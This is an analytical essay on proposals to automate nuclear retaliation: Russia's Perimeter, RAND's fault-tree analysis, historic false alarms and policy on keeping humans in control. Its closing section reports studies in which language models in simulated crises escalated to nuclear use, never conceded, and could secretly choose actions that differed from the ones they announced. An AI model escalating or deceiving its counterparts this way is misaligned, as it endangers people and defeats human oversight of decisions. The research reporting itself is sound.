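A few missiles from offshore could kill the president and wreck command centres in Washington. Destroying hundreds of silos far inland would take a much larger attack, with longer flight times and more missiles to detect, and would still leave the submarines at sea. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, made this point to Field, saying that a country with a secure second strike can probably absorb some variation in the speed of an attack because it can always retaliate. He thought this was the main reason the United States would not build an automated system.

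Lowther and McGiffin reply that a second strike means accepting a first one. That is true, but it is also true of their own system, because an automatic launch does not stop missiles already on their way. Americans would die under either policy unless the threat of retaliation had deterred the attack. A faster launch mainly saves missiles that would otherwise be destroyed in their silos and ensures that a person or a machine gives the order before communications fail.

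Only the old decapitation problem remains from the time argument. If an attack kills the president within six minutes, someone else needs the authority to respond and a link to the submarines. Advance authority for commanders, which the United States used for decades, deals with this, as do O'Brien's command posts and letters. These arrangements are dangerous because they let more people order a launch, but unlike a machine that must act within six minutes, they can all wait for proof that an attack has happened.

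### The reception and the sequels

Field's article introduced the proposal to a wider audience as a plan to give artificial intelligence control of the launch button. He mentioned the other options but thought Lowther and McGiffin clearly preferred this one. Their article's title and the space they give this option support his reading, but their conclusion does not.

The most direct official response came from Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019) reported his remarks at a Georgetown University conference that September. Shanahan said nobody was keener than he was to bring artificial intelligence into the Defense Department, but he made an exception for nuclear command and control. He had read the article proposing an American system, and his "immediate answer" was "No.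 We do not." His center worked on projects such as predicting helicopter engine breakdowns and had no part in modernising nuclear command, control and communications.

Shanahan called nuclear use "the ultimate human decision", but he also cited the immaturity of the technology. Only the first reason would still apply to a machine that worked well. He later settled on that reason, writing in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that decisions to launch should remain "the sole domain of human leaders".

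Lowther answered the critics on 4 October 2019. He said he and McGiffin had chosen a provocative title to attract readers to a neglected subject, and that critics had turned the article into a straw man. He restated the time problem slightly differently, saying that leaders have to evaluate an attack, choose a response and order it before both the thick line and the thin line fail. This makes the survival of communications as important as missile flight time, and brings his concern closer to the one O'Brien's remedies address.

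Lowther did not withdraw the fourth option. He wrote that critics expect artificial intelligence to be perfect but accept that people make mistakes under stress and in groups, and that the limits of the technology in 2019 might not last "one, five, or ten years". He also predicted that competition with Russia and China might force the United States to adopt technologies that its leaders were then ruling out. He was right that artificial intelligence would advance quickly, but better software does not refute O'Brien's argument that most of the new weapons do not change how long the president would have to decide.

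Reiner and Wehsener (2019), in *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control*, complained in November that the public argument consisted largely of Terminator jokes and exasperated tweets. In March 2024 Lowther and McGiffin returned to War on the Rocks with a sequel, "America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever". Other writers had not moved towards their view. Lin (2025) describes a chatbot-assisted search in February 2025 that found several hundred items on artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons published since 2022. After he excluded those expressing the American military's views, most of the rest were negative, chiefly because the writers feared accidental escalation.

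### Policy on human control

The American government has rejected the full version of the proposal. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress stated as policy that the use of artificial intelligence should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out such a decision. A system that detected an attack and sent the launch orders by itself would contradict both, though a later administration can write a new review and Congress can change its policy.

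In August 2024, General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, described the military's position on artificial intelligence. The Washington Times (2024) reported that American strategic forces do not allow it to authorise nuclear operations, although China and Russia might. Cotton wanted machine learning to help people analyse large amounts of intelligence and surveillance data, which is close to the modest version of Lowther and McGiffin's proposal.

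At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who had argued for such a commitment, called the progress since then "modest" in a follow-up for War on the Rocks. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* describes the statement as an easy commitment, since leaders are unlikely to give a computer this power anyway, but concedes that Perimeter is a possible counterexample. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* similarly argues that elected leaders would face a public outcry if they delegated the decision, and that authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power over important decisions.

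That argument fits the Soviet record fairly well, since the military rejected a fully automatic trigger. But it applies only to leaders who expect to be alive. A leader who fears decapitation gives up little by authorising a machine to act after his death. Russia took no part in the Lima agreement, and if Khalin is right, Perimeter can already work automatically.

On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which do not have nuclear weapons themselves, called on all nuclear-armed countries to ensure human control of their weapons, according to *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Daily Sitka Sentinel. They also warned about artificial intelligence in early warning and in command and control. All nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted the conference. Karim (2026), in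 *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*, reports that experts at a related forum that week made the reverse of Lowther and McGiffin's argument, warning that artificial intelligence in defence systems could itself leave leaders with less time to weigh their options and defuse a crisis.

The reference to early warning matters because a promise of human control over the final decision still allows most of the process to be automated. Arms Control Association's *'Skynet' Revisited* argues that the Pentagon's plans for NC3 would keep a person in charge of the launch, while machines did much of the work of assessing the enemy's intentions and narrowing down the possible responses. Software would identify the attack and prepare a short list of responses, and a president would have six minutes to choose from it. This arrangement could fully comply with the Lima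 agreement.

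## How automated retaliation could launch by mistake

Designers could have a machine retaliate either on warning of an attack or after one. A machine that acts on warning, as in the full version of the 2019 proposal, would launch while the missiles were still in flight, so one convincing false alarm could start a war. A machine that acts after an attack, as Perimeter would in automatic mode, would wait for explosions and lost contact. A mistaken launch would then also require an explosion, or something that resembles one, and a failure of the machine's links to the leadership.

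Podvig thinks the warning stage deserves more concern. He worries about automating the assessment of early-warning data in both Russia and the United States, and about automating the preliminary command in Russia. He writes that Russia has already automated both steps and the United States has automated the first. A mistaken preliminary command would not launch anything by itself, but a launch would then depend only on the remaining conditions being met.

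### Yarynich's argument for waiting

Yarynich believed that Perimeter made an accidental war less likely. He told the journalist Nicholas Thompson, whose 2009 Wired article is the subject of WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, a post on a wargaming site, that its purpose was "to avoid a tragic mistake". In his account, if a Soviet radar picked up something ominous but unclear, leaders could switch Perimeter on and wait, rather than fire at once for fear of being killed before they could retaliate. The system would stand down if the signal turned out to be a flock of geese. Explosions at home would confirm a real attack, and they are much easier to verify than launches on another continent.

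*False Alarms, True Dangers?* (Barrett, RAND Corporation, 2016) adds that the system's most important audience may have been Russia's own generals. It gave them enough confidence in retaliation to accept waiting instead of striking first or launching on warning. That would help explain why the Soviet Union felt no need to announce it.

Perimeter can reduce the risk from false alarms about missiles in flight, but only if leaders actually wait instead of launching on warning. The system makes waiting easier but doesn't ensure it, and Russia's published doctrine still leaves room for launch on warning. Switching the system on also creates a new risk, because while it is on, a launch can happen without the leaders. Whether the benefit outweighs this risk depends on how easily the other launch conditions could be met by accident.

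### RAND's fault tree

Barrett examined this with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an unwanted outcome and works back through the events that would have to cause it. His outcome is a Russian launch at the United States after a false indication from Perimeter. It requires all of the following:

- Perimeter exists and works.
- Russian leaders believe they are in a crisis or a conventional war with the United States.
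- They switch the system on.
- The system registers false signs of an American nuclear attack.
- The operator in the bunker lets the launch proceed.

In automatic mode, the last requirement no longer applies. The false signs are an apparent nuclear explosion near Moscow and a loss of command links at about the same time. Barrett considers a meteoroid or a terrorist's nuclear bomb as possible causes of the apparent explosion, and a cyberattack, criminal activity or a technical accident as possible causes of the lost links.

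An exploding meteoroid could be mistaken for a nuclear strike, but it is very unlikely to cause a launch. About eight asteroids a year explode in the atmosphere with at least a kiloton of energy. In October 1990 American satellites registered one over the Pacific as a possible nuclear explosion, and the Defense Department took months to establish what it was. If such explosions are spread evenly over the Earth, one would happen within 50 kilometres of Moscow about every 8,000 years. To cause a launch, it would also have to coincide with a crisis and a communications failure.

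A nuclear bomb is more worrying because it can both trigger the sensors and cut communications. In Barrett's scenario, Russia has gone on nuclear alert and leaders have secretly activated the system. Heavy traffic and cyberattacks are already disrupting the bunker's communications. Two days later, terrorists set off a nuclear weapon near Washington and, two minutes after that, another in the Moscow region. The Moscow blast triggers the sensors and cuts the bunker's links to headquarters, along with ordinary radio and television, but some links to the missiles survive. The official in the bunker has felt the shock, and his console shows that every condition is met. He doesn't know about the Washington explosion and has no way to learn more. He can launch within the next hour.

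ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* says the system first detects an explosion and then tries to contact the leaders. If so, it checks communications when the result is least informative, because the blast may have just destroyed the communication links. In a conventional war, the bunker might lose contact before any nuclear weapon exploded, because, as Barrett notes, standard Western air doctrine calls for attacks on command centres. A single explosion from any source would then meet the remaining condition for launch.

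Sensors can measure an explosion without identifying who caused it. Soviet leaders might have treated one detonation as an accident, but an automatic system would follow the threshold its designers had chosen. Even so, Barrett reports the view that a Dead Hand could be less dangerous than launch on warning, and his tree supports it. False missile alarms have happened repeatedly, whereas nobody has seen a nuclear explosion near Moscow.

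### What a second signal is worth

Barrett's tree gives no probabilities for its events. If the events were independent, multiplying their probabilities would give a tiny result. But a crisis makes several of them more likely at the same time, so multiplying would understate the risk.

Suppose the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 each year, the warning system detects 99 percent of real attacks, and it gives one false alarm every ten years. The probability that an indication is real is approximately:

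P = (a × d) / (a × d + f × s)

Here a is the yearly chance of an attack, d is the share of attacks detected, f is the number of false alarms a year, and s is the share of false alarms in which a required second signal also appears. With no second signal required, s is 1, and P is 0.00099 / 0.10099, or about 1 in 100. Almost every alarm is false, even with a very good detector, because attacks are so rare.

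The system could also require a second signal that always appears in a real attack and appears in only 1 in 10,000 false alarms. A shared fault, such as a faulty computer that handles both signals, could raise that rate to 1 in 100.

| Requirement for launch | One false indication every | Share of indications that are real |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm alone | 10 years | About 1 in 100 |
| Alarm and independent second signal | 100,000 years | About 99 in 100 |
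| Alarm and second signal with a shared fault | 1,000 years | About 50 in 100 |

With the shared fault, the probability that an attack is real when both signals appear falls from near certainty to about 50 percent, even though the second signal is still absent from 99 percent of false alarms. A designer who tested each sensor separately might never notice the fault.

If a crisis raises the hypothetical chance of an attack to 1 in 10, even the system with the shared fault is right about 99 times in 100 when it indicates an attack. But false indications do not become rarer, and they may become more common because, as Barrett points out, officers in a crisis may have to treat weak alarms as serious when they cannot resolve them in time.

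Comparing satellite and radar reports offers little protection when the error arises in the equipment that combines or transmits them. Such errors have occurred at NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command. In 1979 a training tape played by mistake on its computers showed a large Soviet attack, and in 1980 a faulty chip produced false warnings of incoming missiles.

Soviet early-warning systems also produced false alarms. Podvig writes that on 13 January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran its combat computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. The computer simulated an attack from China, and the warning reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the projected impact. In March 1979 a computer processed a calibration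 track of an American missile as real. Neither alarm triggered the procedure for retaliation.

### Petrov and the mistaken alert order

The best-known false alarm came on the night of 26 September 1983, at the command centre for Soviet early-warning satellites. The system had formally entered service only nine months earlier. Its computer reported a missile launch from the United States and, a few minutes later, several more, which raised the warning to "missile attack". The crew found no fault in the equipment or software. But the operators could also see the picture from the satellite's sensors, which did not confirm the launches. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, reported that the alarm was false.

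Petrov later said he doubted the warning because a surprise attack seemed unlikely even in that tense autumn, a real one would involve far more missiles, and the system was new and known to make mistakes. An investigation reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

Podvig thinks the usual account, in which Petrov prevented a nuclear war, overstates the danger. The alarm had probably already passed automatically to the General Staff, where such alarms arrived fairly regularly, and officers there would probably have recognised it as false without Petrov. Podvig found no evidence that they considered acting on it. If they had acted on it, they could at most have obtained the preliminary command from the leaders. Everyone would then have waited for explosions, and none would have come.

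Petrov's doubt stopped the error early, though the procedure would probably have caught it later anyway. An automatic system that launched on the satellite alarm alone would have had neither protection. A system that also required radar confirmation would probably not have launched, because there were no missiles for the radars to detect. The 1983 alarm is therefore a strong argument against automating launch on warning from a single type of sensor, but a weaker one against Perimeter.

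In the mid-1970s, a technical malfunction sent the command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces an automatically generated order to go on combat alert. Of about thirty centres, only one, at division level, obeyed. The others recognised the order as a mistake and ignored the standard procedure. Podvig, following Yarynich's terms, calls this an erroneous preliminary command in his 2026 article, but he explains in his 2025 paper that it was an order to raise readiness and would not have made a launch possible.

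Software programmed to carry out such an order would have put all thirty units on alert. However, officers who feel free to ignore a false order may also ignore a genuine one, which makes automation attractive to a government that wants retaliation to be certain. The officers' scepticism came partly from working with unreliable equipment. Operators of a system that had worked perfectly for years might be much slower to doubt it.

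Podvig considers the policy of waiting for explosions perhaps the most important protection the Soviet Union had against a mistaken launch. The policy did not depend on having an officer like Petrov at every post, but it would give no protection if Russia really adopted launch on warning.

### What artificial intelligence would add

A machine-learning system needs examples, and there has never been a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed countries. Designers can collect years of data on rocket tests, exercises and false alarms, but they have to simulate a massive attack. They could measure how often the software raises a false alarm in peacetime, but not how it behaves in a real nuclear attack, the situation they built it for.

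O'Brien expects adversaries to flood an automated system's sensors with misleading data before a crisis, if only to hide their own movements. Once fighting starts, the satellites and other platforms that collect the data become targets, as do the networks that carry it, some of which are commercial. He contrasts this with Lowther and McGiffin's example of the game Go. Unlike a military system, which could not be sure its data is real, a Go program always has the position of every stone, even if it can't tell what its opponent is planning.

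If the software treats a lost data feed as a sign of attack, ordinary damage in a conventional war could push it towards launch. If it tolerates such losses easily, it may miss a real attack, and O'Brien asks how it would then improve on the people it replaced. Perimeter is particularly exposed to this problem because it treats silence from the leadership as evidence of an attack.

Lowther's reply, that critics demand perfection from machines while accepting human error, has some force. O'Brien himself admits that people would struggle with the same data. Software should be compared with a frightened official who has six minutes, and good software might well read a radar track better than he does. But thirty copies of one program given the same input would tend to make the same mistake, whereas people's mistakes tend to differ, as the thirty command centres showed.

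Keeping a person in the process does not automatically solve this problem. Podvig applies his point about the operator and the red light to the people who assess warnings. If they act automatically, their presence may not matter. Petrov was useful because he had a separate picture to check, general knowledge about how a war might start, and a way to report his doubts. The official in Barrett's bunker has the console and the memory of a shock wave, so he could still refuse but would have almost nothing to base his refusal on.

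### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have recently begun to test how large language models, the technology behind chatbots, behave in nuclear crises. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises an early experiment in which five models played eight countries in a simulated 14-day crisis, choosing among 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to war. All five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably.

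Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a more elaborate test at King's College London. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

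At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Full strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and a rule that simulated accidents caused the other two cases. Under this rule, a nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side that had taken the action was told the escalation was accidental. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the rule turned both into full strategic nuclear war.

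GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. Tests without time pressure could therefore make a model look much safer than it would be in a system meant for a six-minute decision. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from that of the other features of those scenarios.

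A larger study seems to point the other way. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to choose a course of action in 151 expert-written scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model.

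Part of the difference from Payne's result arises because he counted whole games, each with about 31 separate decisions by the two sides. If each decision carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, nearly half of the games would include nuclear use. The rest of the difference probably comes from the set-up, since Payne's models faced an opponent who responded to their moves and were supposed to win the game.

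*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that the language of a prompt, a seemingly irrelevant detail, could change whether a model launched a nuclear strike. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country whose opponent could not retaliate. Five launched in most conditions, and four of those did so almost every time. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one. The launch rates themselves mean little because Touchent presented the task as a board game in which launching always won. The difference between languages is more informative because the strategic position was identical.

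None of these experiments can show how often a real launch system would fire by mistake. The models received written descriptions of a crisis, not raw data from radars and satellites, and they controlled no weapons. They were general-purpose chatbots, not the narrow program that Lowther and McGiffin expected. None of the three 2026 studies compared the models with people doing the same task. Newer models may also behave differently. Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions.

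The results apply more directly to software that advises people. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that no method can yet verify whether an advanced model will avoid catastrophic escalation in military use. Consistency is easier to test, and the models did poorly. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of the questions, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and neither in others. If a president were choosing from a model's short list, whether it included a nuclear option could depend on which run the staff used.
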